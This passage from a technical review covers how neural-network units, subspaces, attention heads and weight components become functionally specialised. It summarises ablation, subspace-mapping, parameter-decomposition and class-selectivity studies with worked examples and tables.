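Training a permutation to find a better grouping of units in the tanh network raised its score only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore has clear specialised parts for these tasks when divided into subspaces, but none when divided into units. The softplus network has specialised parts under every division. Its score drops slightly, from 0.73 with the rotation to 0.70 with the invertible linear map. Every rotation is also an invertible linear map, so the linear family contains a map at least as good as the rotation, and the drop must come from how the maps were trained and tested.

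In practice, the maximum of the index is about 0.8, not 1. A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network guessing directions at random would be right a fifth of the time, and an ablation that reduced it to guessing would lower its accuracy by about 0.8. An index of 0.47 is therefore a substantial dissociation.

The results in the appendix suggest that the method separates only tasks with little in common. Saha and colleagues also tried to separate DM1 from a version with a delay between the stimuli, and from a version in which a cue indicates which stimuli to attend to. Even with the best settings for the linear map, no score exceeded 0.06 in either type of network. Both variants require the same comparison as DM1, so we should expect this failure if the network reuses one mechanism.

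In another experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal for which one to report. Dividing the units or rotating the space gave scores near zero whatever the size of the subspaces, but linear maps separated the two tasks. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 0.87 to 0.51, which is about chance, but accuracy on colour only fell to 0.84. Ablating the colour subspace lowered accuracy on colour to 0.56 and on motion to 0.85. These averages give an index of about 0.28, and the maximum here is about 0.37 because each task has two choices.

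Ablating the leftover block lowered accuracy on both the motion and colour tasks to about 0.72. So the networks also had a part that both tasks used, and "two modules" would be a poor description of them.

Results from the same networks show why an experimenter can't simply ablate whatever direction a probe finds. Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find two directions, one that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence and one that did the same for colour. These explained 77% and 76% of the variance, respectively. A third direction almost perfectly predicted the signal for which task to do. Yet removing any one of these directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks evidently did not depend on those directions alone, even for the task signal, which they needed to select the right task.

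### Whether the map finds a division or makes one

A flexible enough map might produce a dissociation in any network, which would make finding one uninformative. The maps for the 11-task networks give some reason to worry about this. Saha and colleagues started them from the ranking of units by variance, repeatedly computed a rough version of the dissociation score during training, and kept the map that scored best. On the rough score, a rotation therefore can't do worse than the unit ranking it started from. This builds in part of the ordering in the tanh column, but not the size of the gaps, and the final scores come from new trials.

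The controls are fairly convincing. For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues drew 100 random maps that stretched by exactly the same amounts as the learned map but in other directions. These had an average index of 0.0009, against 0.261 for the learned maps. Maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010, and they are the better control because they were trained too. The failure to separate DM1 from its variants is a further check, because those maps had real answers to learn from.

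Restricting the maps to linear ones is essential. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that every network matches every algorithm if the map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's steps can be any function. They also found non-linear maps that perfectly matched language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for the Mary and John task, which those models cannot do. Linear maps avoid this problem, but they would miss anything a network encodes non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Saha and colleagues' limit on stretching is a similar judgement. In an image model, some of their maps stretched one direction around 10,000 times as much as another.

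Even with a linear map, the experimenter chooses the two functions. Suppose the tasks for the toy layer had been to report the sum a + b and the difference a − b. Neuron n₂ carries the sum and n₁ carries the difference, so ablating single neurons would give a perfect double dissociation, even though the layer hasn't changed. A successful map shows that a network can lose one named function and keep another. This is a demanding test in a recurrent network, because the altered activity has to pass through many further nonlinear steps, but it doesn't show that the network is divided into those two functions rather than some other pair.

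### What the tests on vision and language models show

Saha and colleagues also looked for subspaces for content and style in image models, and for meaning and grammar in language models. They had no pair of tasks with known answers for these models, so they trained the maps on matched examples. In the content subspace, training pulled together two versions of the same scene in different artistic styles and pushed other images away. In the style subspace, it pulled together different scenes in the same style.

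The test images showed 100 scenes, each in 100 styles. For every image, Saha and colleagues found the 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. With a linear map for the image model Swin-Base, images of the same style were 16.1 times as common among neighbours in the style subspace as in the content subspace, and images with the same content were 5.3 times as common in the content subspace. Rotations gave ratios of 7.2 and 2.6. Permutations gave ratios of about 1, so they did not separate style from content. In ResNet models, even linear maps gave ratios close to 1. In three language models, separation improved in a broadly similar way from permutations to linear maps when the task was to retrieve a paraphrase or a sentence with the same grammatical template.

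The abstract describes content and style, and grammar and meaning, as dissociating "under subspace ablation", but the experiments on these models used retrieval and involved no ablation. Retrieval, much like a probe, shows what a subspace encodes, and the study's own motion and colour directions show that a network may not depend on what a direction encodes. Saha and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the natural next step is to remove the content subspace and test whether the model loses the ability to recognise objects while still judging texture. The study's only evidence for causally specialised subspaces therefore comes from the recurrent networks.

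### One feature carried by many units

Redundancy is another reason to ablate directions. If 100 units each carry a hundredth of a signal, removing one unit lowers the signal by only 1%, while removing the direction they share eliminates it.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found a similar result in a language model with 125 million parameters. The model is unusual in that some of its feed-forward units compute explicit logical combinations such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer distinguishes frequent function tokens, such as commas and "the", from content words. Ablating it changed the prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats (one extra nat means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by a factor of about 2.7). However, removing the whole function-versus-content direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage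 as removing a random direction. Removing a direction that marks sentence boundaries did 228 times as much damage as removing a random one.

Oskin concludes that in a redundant network one must ablate directions rather than units. The contrast with single units supports this, but the two large ratios are weaker evidence than they appear. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, so a random direction may capture very little of that variation. A direction with equally large activations would be a fairer comparison. The ratios also measure importance, whereas specialisation depends on how concentrated the damage was where the feature applies. That concentration was a factor of only 1.6 for the function-word direction and 4.2 for the sentence-boundary direction, which is therefore more plausibly specialised.

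### Two sets of heads with the same effect

Redundancy can also mean that there is more than one answer to where a function is. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed state forward through the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens as a transformer does. A gate in each head controls how strongly the model writes each token into that state, and many gates open especially wide at boundaries, such as a line break or the marker that begins a text.

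They selected heads in two ways. Set A contained heads whose gates responded specifically to the opening marker, and set B contained the most active heads. In the larger of two models, only 13 of the 254 heads in set B were also in set A. Jiang and Zhang then suppressed each set and compared the increase in loss with the increase from suppressing equally many random heads. They did the same after taking the shared heads out of both sets. The results, in nats, were:

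| Model and predicted tokens | A | B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first tokens of the text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, first tokens of the text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

A researcher who had found only set A or only set B would probably have called it "the circuit" for handling boundaries. Jiang and Zhang conclude that a single probe can find a circuit but can't show that it is the only one.

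If the two sets were separate routes to the same effect, then even without the shared heads, both should still do more damage than random heads. The last two columns show this only for line breaks in the larger model. For the first tokens of the text in that model, the 13 shared heads account for essentially all of set B's effect. In the smaller model, the rest of set A does less damage than random heads. The table is good evidence that neither selection picks out a unique set, but weaker evidence that the network has two complete mechanisms.

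The gate signal used to choose set A also mattered little. Removing its input-dependent part changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the output of the same heads raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The experimenters had used the signal to find important heads, but it was not what made those heads important.

Jiang and Zhang did not find this pattern in the older Mamba-1, where every channel has its own gate, or in four transformers. They suggest that it arises when many channels share one gate, so that no gate serves only one kind of boundary. Their experiments fit this explanation, but the models also differ in their training data and in other parts of their design. A researcher can test for the problem in any model with little work by finding a second set of heads with a different method and ablating the heads that appear in only one of the two sets.

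### Parts among the weights

Neurons, heads and subspaces are all places where activity occurs. *Parameter decomposition* looks for parts among the weights that produce the activity. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece of the weight matrix reads the activity along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. Both directions can involve any number of neurons, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

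Infinitely many sums give the same matrix, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. The pieces should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary on any given input. An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), had the same three requirements. Both versions also have a stricter goal, that removing any combination of the pieces unnecessary on a given input, wholly or partly, should not change the output.

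The strict rule matters when two pieces cancel each other. In the Space Invaders network, cutting both the harmful connection and the loop that suppressed it did little damage, but cutting the loop alone did severe damage. A method that only removed all the unnecessary pieces together might discard both and miss what they were doing, whereas the strict rule counts both as necessary.

Nobody can test every combination, so the earlier version tested some at random during training. Bushnaq and colleagues also search for damaging ones. A second network learns to predict how important each piece is for every token, from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 0 can be scaled down by any amount, and one with importance 1 must stay unchanged. The search uses gradients to find the permitted combination that most disrupts the output, and training then adjusts the pieces to reduce that disruption.

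Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed for, about 10,000 remained in use, and on average only 205 were necessary for a given token. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. One pair, for example, detects "it" together with a linking verb such as "is". Ablating a single head would remove parts of several such mechanisms.

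Some of this specialisation comes from the method, because training penalises pieces for being necessary often. Evidence that the division reflects the model therefore has to come from how well the model works with the unimportant pieces removed, and the results are mixed. The intact model has a loss of 2.71 nats per token. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Removing the unimportant pieces by random amounts instead gives a loss of 2.84.

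Removing combinations of pieces chosen to do damage does far more harm. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's output by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. It was about 67 when they set all the model's weight matrices to zero. Searching for a damaging combination produced a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The pieces that the method labels unnecessary can therefore be removed without much loss in most combinations, but not in all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not necessarily be desirable.

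Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activity along v was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

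## How training produces specialised components

In the toy network with y = 2h₁ − h₂, one training step moved the two units' incoming weights in opposite directions because their outgoing weights had opposite signs. The general formula for these weight changes shows how similar units can become specialised over many training steps.

### The correction to one unit

Take a network with one hidden layer:

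y = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

Here x is the list of inputs, wⱼ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j, wⱼ·x is their weighted sum, σ is the nonlinear function and vⱼ is the unit's outgoing weight. If the correct output is t and the loss is L = ½(y − t)², the derivatives are

∂L/∂wⱼ = (y − t) · vⱼ · σ′(wⱼ·x) · x

∂L/∂vⱼ = (y − t) · σ(wⱼ·x)

Gradient descent updates each weight by subtracting a small multiple of the loss gradient for that weight. Consider a network with one hidden layer, a single output y, a target t and a squared-error loss. The gradient for hidden unit j's incoming weights is proportional to the product of the error (y − t), the unit's outgoing weight vⱼ, the slope σ′ of its activation function, and the input. The error is the same for every unit, but vⱼ is not, so two units that respond identically get different corrections to their incoming weights if they affect the output differently.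 The slope is 0 for a ReLU unit that is off, so its incoming weights change only on inputs it already responds to. The outgoing weight changes in proportion to the unit's activation, so a unit's responses to inputs and its effect on the output shape each other during training.

Suppose a network has two inputs and must output 1 for the pattern (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1). Its two ReLU units both start with incoming weights (1, 1), so they respond identically. Their outgoing weights are 1 and −1, so the output is 0 for both patterns. After one training step on both patterns, with a learning rate of 0.1, the incoming weights are (1.1, 0.9) for the first unit and (0.9, 1.1) for the second. If training continues in very small steps until the error is gone, the incoming weights end at about (1.43, 0.57) and (0.57, 1.43), and the outgoing weights at about 1.17 and −1.17. Ablating the first unit now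 changes the output by 1.67 for (1, 0) and by 0.67 for (0, 1), and ablating the second does the reverse. The units have become both selective and causally specialised, although only their outgoing weights differed at the start.

If both units now have an outgoing weight of 0.5, the output is 1 for both patterns, which is right for (1, 0) and wrong by 2 for (0, 1). After one step, both units have incoming weights (1, 0.9) and an outgoing weight of 0.3. They will get the same correction at every later step, unless something like dropout affects them differently. The pair acts as a single ReLU unit, which cannot raise the output for one pattern and lower it for the other, so this network never learns the task. Random starting weights prevent this by making the units differ.

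### Starting weights

Random weights make units different, but they don't ensure that the units end up with different jobs. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, treat learning as a race between pathways. Their simplest network has two hidden units and no nonlinear function, and each unit forms one pathway from the inputs to the output. The speed of a pathway depends on its imbalance,

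λ = v² − ‖w‖²

which is the square of its outgoing weight minus the sum of the squares of its incoming weights. Training in small steps leaves λ unchanged. In the example above, it is −1 for both units before training and still −1 afterwards.

For standardised, uncorrelated inputs, a pathway's rate of learning depends on k = √(4s² + λ²), where s measures how strongly the inputs predict the target and λ is the imbalance between the pathway's outgoing and incoming weights. With s = 1, raising λ from 0 to 3 raises k from 2 to 3.6. If the faster pathway finishes before the slower one has learned much, hardly any error remains to correct, so the slower one stays idle. If the two have similar imbalances, both learn part of the task. Jarvis and colleagues considered only pathways whose outgoing weights start larger than their incoming ones.

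Jarvis and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks with two hidden units to copy a "teacher" network with one. Earlier work had found that units with S-shaped activation functions specialise in such experiments and ReLU units do not. The researchers produced the opposite result by choosing the starting weights. With either activation function, specialisation depended most on how unequal the two outgoing weights were at the start.

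With one teacher there is only one task, so "specialised" here means that one unit performs all of it. This is concentrated importance, which regularisation also produced in Dixit and colleagues' digit classifiers. It can lead to causal specialisation if a second task follows, because the unused unit is available to learn it. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by adding a training penalty for changing the weights that mattered for the first task. With a suitable penalty, the network did both tasks well if one unit had been left unused. If both units had shared the first task, the network forgot it under a weak penalty and failed to learn the second task under a strong one.

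The training method also affects whether individual neurons stand out. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, compared how well a small share of image models' neurons and an equal number of random directions predicted one person's brain scans. Among vision transformers of the same design, the predictions depended more on particular neurons when the models had learned from image captions or unlabelled images than when they had learned to classify, even in layers with no nonlinear function at the output. The optimiser may be the cause, since many optimisers keep a separate running record for each weight and so treat the neurons' own axes differently from other directions. However, the study measures only what neurons have in common with a brain, so it does not show what they do in the model.

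### Tasks that share a hidden layer

When a hidden unit feeds several outputs, its correction contains a sum over all of them, Σₖ (yₖ − tₖ)vₖⱼ, so two tasks that share the unit both affect how its incoming weights change. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, worked out the consequences for linear networks.

Jarvis and colleagues studied one dataset of eight objects, each with a size, a shape and a colour, with two options for each, and a position of its own. Some outputs depend only on the three features, while others are unique to each object. A network can produce the feature-based outputs by using the features, which also works for new objects, or by memorising the answer for each position. Jarvis and colleagues proved that an ordinary, fully connected network always learns a mixture of the two. Giving each group of outputs its own hidden layer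 removes some of the mixing, but the feature-based outputs still depend partly on position. The mixing disappears only if the designer also separates the inputs.

A module that relied on position for 1% of its output would fail this standard, even though ablating it might harm little besides the feature-based task. The proof rules out perfectly pure modules in an undivided network, but not strongly specialised ones.

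Jarvis and colleagues also trained image networks on rows of three handwritten digits. One set of outputs identified each digit, and another identified the whole number, from 0 to 999. A network with separate convolutional layers for the two sets identified individual digits almost perfectly in new images, while one with shared layers did much worse. Both halves of the divided network received the whole image, so the experiment supports separating the outputs but doesn't test whether the inputs also need to be separated.

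### Scarce neurons and connections

Béna and Goodman varied the resources of a divided network in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. In their main experiment, each of two recurrent modules received one handwritten digit. The network had to choose one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise, so each module needed to send the other only one bit of information.

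The number of connections helps explain why only extreme separation produced strong specialisation. If p is the fraction of possible between-module connections that exist, the modularity score is Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), which cannot exceed 0.5. Even at a Q of 0.4, two modules of 25 neurons each have about 69 connections in each direction, which can carry far more than one bit.

The effect of scarcity depended on which digits each module received. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if they were too small to recognise both. When each module received its own digit, the number of connections between them mattered most. Specialisation was also weak when the two digits were usually the same, because a module that recognised one could then often identify the other.

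A module's degree of specialisation could change while the network processed a single input, although the weights stayed fixed. Specialisation fell as soon as the modules began to exchange information over many connections. When only one digit had appeared, both modules came to carry information about it.

These experiments are weaker evidence about causal roles than they seem, because all three of Béna and Goodman's measures concern the information in the modules' activity. Even the one called "module ablation" trains a separate classifier to read the digits from both modules and then removes one module from that classifier's input, so it doesn't measure how removing the module affects the network itself.

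### Branches in image networks

Researchers had noticed the effects of restricted communication long before these experiments. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was split in its first two layers into two branches that could not exchange information, so that it could be trained on two graphics processors. One branch developed detectors for black-and-white stripes and the other for colour. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other networks, or train on pictures of places instead of objects.

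Later layers can also divide features between branches. In one layer of the classifier InceptionV1, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related neurons are in a branch with 96 of 480. If each neuron had landed in a branch independently, the probabilities of these results would be below one in 10⁸ and one in 10²⁰. Related detectors probably don't develop independently, so these figures overstate the evidence against chance, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Both branches apply their weights to larger patches of the image than neighbouring branches do, which might favour some features, but patch size alone would not explain why one branch contains the colour detectors and the other the curve detectors.

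Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. If the first part of a branch happens to contain a few curve detectors, later units in the branch can build more complex curve features from them, and training then favours further curve detectors in the first part. This is plausible because the gradient that updates a unit depends on how later units use its output, but Voss and colleagues offer the idea as an intuition and did not test it.

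The branches may also follow a division that would exist without them. In an InceptionV1 network whose first two layers have no branches, colour neurons and black-and-white neurons tend to connect strongly to different neurons in the next layer. This finding and the neuron counts are evidence about what neurons respond to and how they connect, but Voss and colleagues did not ablate the branches to see which abilities each one supported.

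### How attention heads grow apart

The attention heads in a transformer layer all read the same residual stream, so the architecture does not assign them different roles. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a simplified case in which several heads must pick out the one token in a sequence that carries a signal. Part of the signal is constant, and part changes sign at random from one sequence to the next. All the heads first align with the constant part, and only later move apart along the part that changes sign. In a simulation with two heads, the first stage began at about time 1 and the second at about time 10. Identical heads would never separate, so the split grows from small differences in their starting weights or from the random choice of training examples.

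Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed the heads of a small language model through training. Their measure reflects how precisely a head's weights must be set. Keep all the other weights fixed, and let V(t) be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that change the loss by less than t. The coefficient is

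λ = −lim (t → 0) log₂[V(t/2) / V(t)]

or the number of times the volume halves when the tolerance t halves. (This λ is unrelated to the imbalance of a pathway.) If the head had one weight w and the loss rose by w², the allowed range would be 2√t wide. Halving t would divide the range by √2, so λ would be ½. A weight with no effect on the loss would add nothing. Wang and colleagues treat a higher coefficient as a sign that the head contains more information.

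Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by repeatedly nudging the head's weights at random and recording how much the loss rises. The method assumes that the trained weights are at a low point of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values.

The model had two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward layers. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first, then diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, the groups matched the types they had identified from the heads' behaviour. Some heads, for instance, attended to the previous token, and others had memorised common phrases. Two were *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, they make the model more likely to predict "B".

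On general text, the two induction heads ended with almost the same coefficient. When Wang and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead, one head's coefficient was clearly higher. They then ablated each head, and the predictions that worsened most involved more punctuation and special characters for this head than for the other. This supports the idea that the head is partly specialised for code, but comparing each head's average effect on code and on ordinary prose would be a more direct test than inspecting the worst cases.

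Some heads changed function during training. After 8,500 training steps, one first-layer head was responsible for predicting "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but by step 50,000 a second-layer head did this instead. Another first-layer head at first completed words such as "transformation" and ended up helping to match brackets. Ablating these heads partway through training would therefore have been misleading about what they do in the finished model.

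Specialisation depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of training steps. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small versions of the language model BERT on datasets of different sizes. Heads whose attention follows grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object, appeared fairly abruptly once the dataset was large enough. In a mathematical model of the same kind as Sagitova and colleagues', heads learn the strongest features of the data first and need more examples to learn weaker ones. With little data and weak regularisation, heads in this model can also become different by fitting chance patterns in the training examples. Different attention patterns alone therefore do not show that heads have useful, distinct functions.

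### Modules that compete for inputs

Training can also reward specialisation directly. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divide a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons, or modules. For each image, the network keeps only the module with the greatest overall activation and sets the others to zero. Unlike Mixtral's experts, the modules need no separate router.

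The method converts the modules' activation levels for each image into shares q that add up to 1, and adds two terms to the usual classification loss:

L = L_task + α[average of H(q) − H(average of q)]

H is the entropy of the shares, −Σ q log q, which is highest when they are equal, and α sets the strength of the two terms. The *sharpness* term, the average of H(q), penalises images that activate several modules about equally. The *balance* term, −H(average of q), penalises sending most images to the same module. With two modules and two images, shares of (0.9, 0.1) for one image and (0.1, 0.9) for the other make the two terms sum to 0.325 − 0.693, or about −0.37, before scaling by α. The sum is zero if both images have shares of (0.9, 0.1) or both have (0.5, 0.5). The terms lower the loss only when the images are divided between the modules, and neither term uses the class labels.

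Rossigneux and Haroun tested the method on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. A network with four modules in the second of its three fully connected hidden layers reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The choice of module became far more informative about the class, with mutual information rising from 0.036 to 0.649 nats (the maximum for four modules is 1.39). Similar classes, such as breeds of dog, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

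To test the modules' causal roles, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that was most active for it. They then ablated each module and compared the loss of accuracy on its own classes with the loss on all the others. For this test they trained networks with modules in both the middle and last hidden layers. They divided an ordinary network's neurons into four groups in the same way, and also included a "clustered" network, whose training had discouraged connections between groups. The losses are in percentage points, and the last column is the gap divided by the sum of the two losses:

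| Network | Hidden layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Middle | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 0.33 |
| Competitive | Last | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 0.50 |
| Clustered | Middle | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 0.41 |
| Clustered | Last | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary | Middle | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary | Last | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 0.20 |

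In the last hidden layer, the gap was much smaller in the ordinary network than in the competitive one. In the middle layer the two gaps were almost equal, although competition had made the choice of module much more informative about the class. But ablating a group in the ordinary network did more harm to every class, so the index was still higher for the competitive network. The clustered network had the largest gap in the middle layer, but one of its modules was the most active for 69 of the 100 classes, whereas each module in the competitive network was the most active for between 23 and 28. These figures all come from one training run per network, so small differences between them mean little.

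Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a control with the same sharpness and balance terms but with every module switched on. Its modules became class-selective too, but the network performed poorly when only the most active module stayed on at test time. This is because, with every module on, the error (y − t) in the gradient depends on their combined output, so training corrects each module only for the error that the others leave. When one module is on at a time, the error depends on that module alone, so it must learn to do all of its layer's work.

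Turning on more modules than were active during training can also reduce accuracy. A network trained with one active module in each of two layers fell from 59.4% accuracy to 36.2% when all the modules were on. Even in the two-unit network described at the start, the correct output depends on both units. Without the second unit, the first outputs 1.67 instead of 1 for the pattern it responds to most.

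## What activity reveals about causal contribution

Recording a unit's activity takes one run of the network per input, while measuring its contribution can take thousands of interventions. Inferring contribution from activity would save a great deal of work. This might work because training links what a unit responds to with what it affects. But the link can fail, as in the toy network, where h₁ and h₂ respond identically and have opposite effects. In 2018, researchers disputed how often it fails in image classifiers.

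### Selective units and overall accuracy

At the time, researchers often explained an image classifier by displaying units that responded to one kind of object. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether such units were important. They gave each unit a *class selectivity* index,

S = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. The index is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit that is equally active for all of them. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss on new images rose.

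In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage caused by ablation was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective channels tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, ablating highly selective channels did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

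The negative correlation between selectivity and importance partly reflects depth. Selectivity rose from early to late layers, while ablations did the most damage in the early layers, and this alone would produce a negative correlation across the whole network. But when Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones, so selective channels were no more important than other channels at any depth.

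"On the importance of single directions for generalization" (Morcos et al., 2018) concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading, and that such units might even harm performance. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations, made channels less selective and networks more robust to ablation. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels were less robust than networks trained on the true labels.

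The index can be low even when a unit clearly separates groups of classes. A unit with an activation of 10 for five of ten classes and 0 for the rest divides the classes perfectly into two groups, but its index is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues repeated their tests with mutual information, which does capture this kind of division, and got similar results. The index also ignores the size of the activations. Averages of 9 and 1 give an index of 0.8, and so do averages of 0.009 and 0.001, although the second unit needs outgoing weights a thousand times as large to have the same effect.

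### Damage to particular classes

A unit that helps with only a few classes can have little effect on average accuracy. If ablating a unit lowers accuracy by 0.30 on each of two classes out of 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, overall accuracy falls by 0.006.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found many units whose removal mainly affects a few classes. They ablated units in two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, and recorded the change in accuracy for each class as well as overall. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

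For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. No removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, so these losses must have been concentrated in a few classes. The overall figure is needed to infer specialisation because removing a unit that every class needs could also cause a large loss on any one class.

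The worst-hit class for any unit will look badly damaged partly by chance, because it is picked from 365 classes. Zhou and colleagues had a good control for this. They randomly rotated the layer's activation space, ablated directions in it instead of units, and recorded the worst-hit class for each direction. Ablating units did more damage to the worst-hit class than ablating random directions did.

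They confirmed that selective units mattered less for overall accuracy, but found that the same selectivity index predicted larger losses on the worst-hit class. A unit's activity also gave some indication of which class that would be. They trained a simple classifier on each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes in three networks, then tested it on two others. It identified the worst-hit class for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

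The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Morcos and colleagues tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts its overall importance, and in these networks it does not. Zhou and colleagues tested whether selectivity predicts how much removing the unit reduces accuracy on particular classes, and it does so moderately well. The warning against studying selective units goes further than Morcos and colleagues' result supports, since a researcher may study a unit to learn which abilities depend on it.

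In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) first chose units by their effect and then examined their activity. They tested how well VGG-16, another classifier of places, could tell ski resorts from everything else (chance is 50%). The four units in its last convolutional layer whose removal lowered this accuracy most responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 of the layer's 512 units lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues kept only those 20 units, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, but accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%.

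Removing these units lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Misclassifying every ski resort would lower it by at most 0.27 points, so other classes must have suffered too. Across the layer, the units that best matched a recognisable concept were those that mattered to many classes. A label such as "snow" may accurately describe what such a unit responds to without showing which scenes depend on the unit.

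Ablating units one at a time can miss units that compensate for each other. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units were broadly important and others mattered for specific classes, and that removing two units together could do more damage than the two separate removals combined. If removing a selective unit alone does little damage, another unit may therefore be doing the same job.

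### Training for or against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided the problem of redundancy by changing how selective all the units became. They trained image classifiers to minimise

L = L_task − α × (average selectivity)

where L_task is the usual classification loss. A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. The average leaves out the output layer, which has to be selective because each of its units stands for a class.

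In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6% with no penalty or reward for selectivity. Penalising selectivity with α = −1 reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was only 0.12, and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. A smaller network, ResNet-20, lost only about two percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the normal level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest α tested, and at α = 5 the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

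The penalty applies to single units, so a network could satisfy it by moving its selectivity into combinations of many units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity. As expected, these were more selective than single units, but they also became less selective as the penalty grew. The penalty had therefore reduced the networks' selectivity, not just moved it into combinations of units.

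The experiment shows that a classifier can do well without strongly class-selective units. But training with the penalty produces a different network, so the result doesn't establish that the selective units in an ordinary classifier are unused. A unit with low class selectivity may also still be causally specialised. The unit that was active for five classes out of ten had a low index, but ablating it might damage performance on only those five.

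A later study by some of the same researchers found that class-selective units are temporarily useful. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50s through training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all layers during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Over the next few epochs it fell in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

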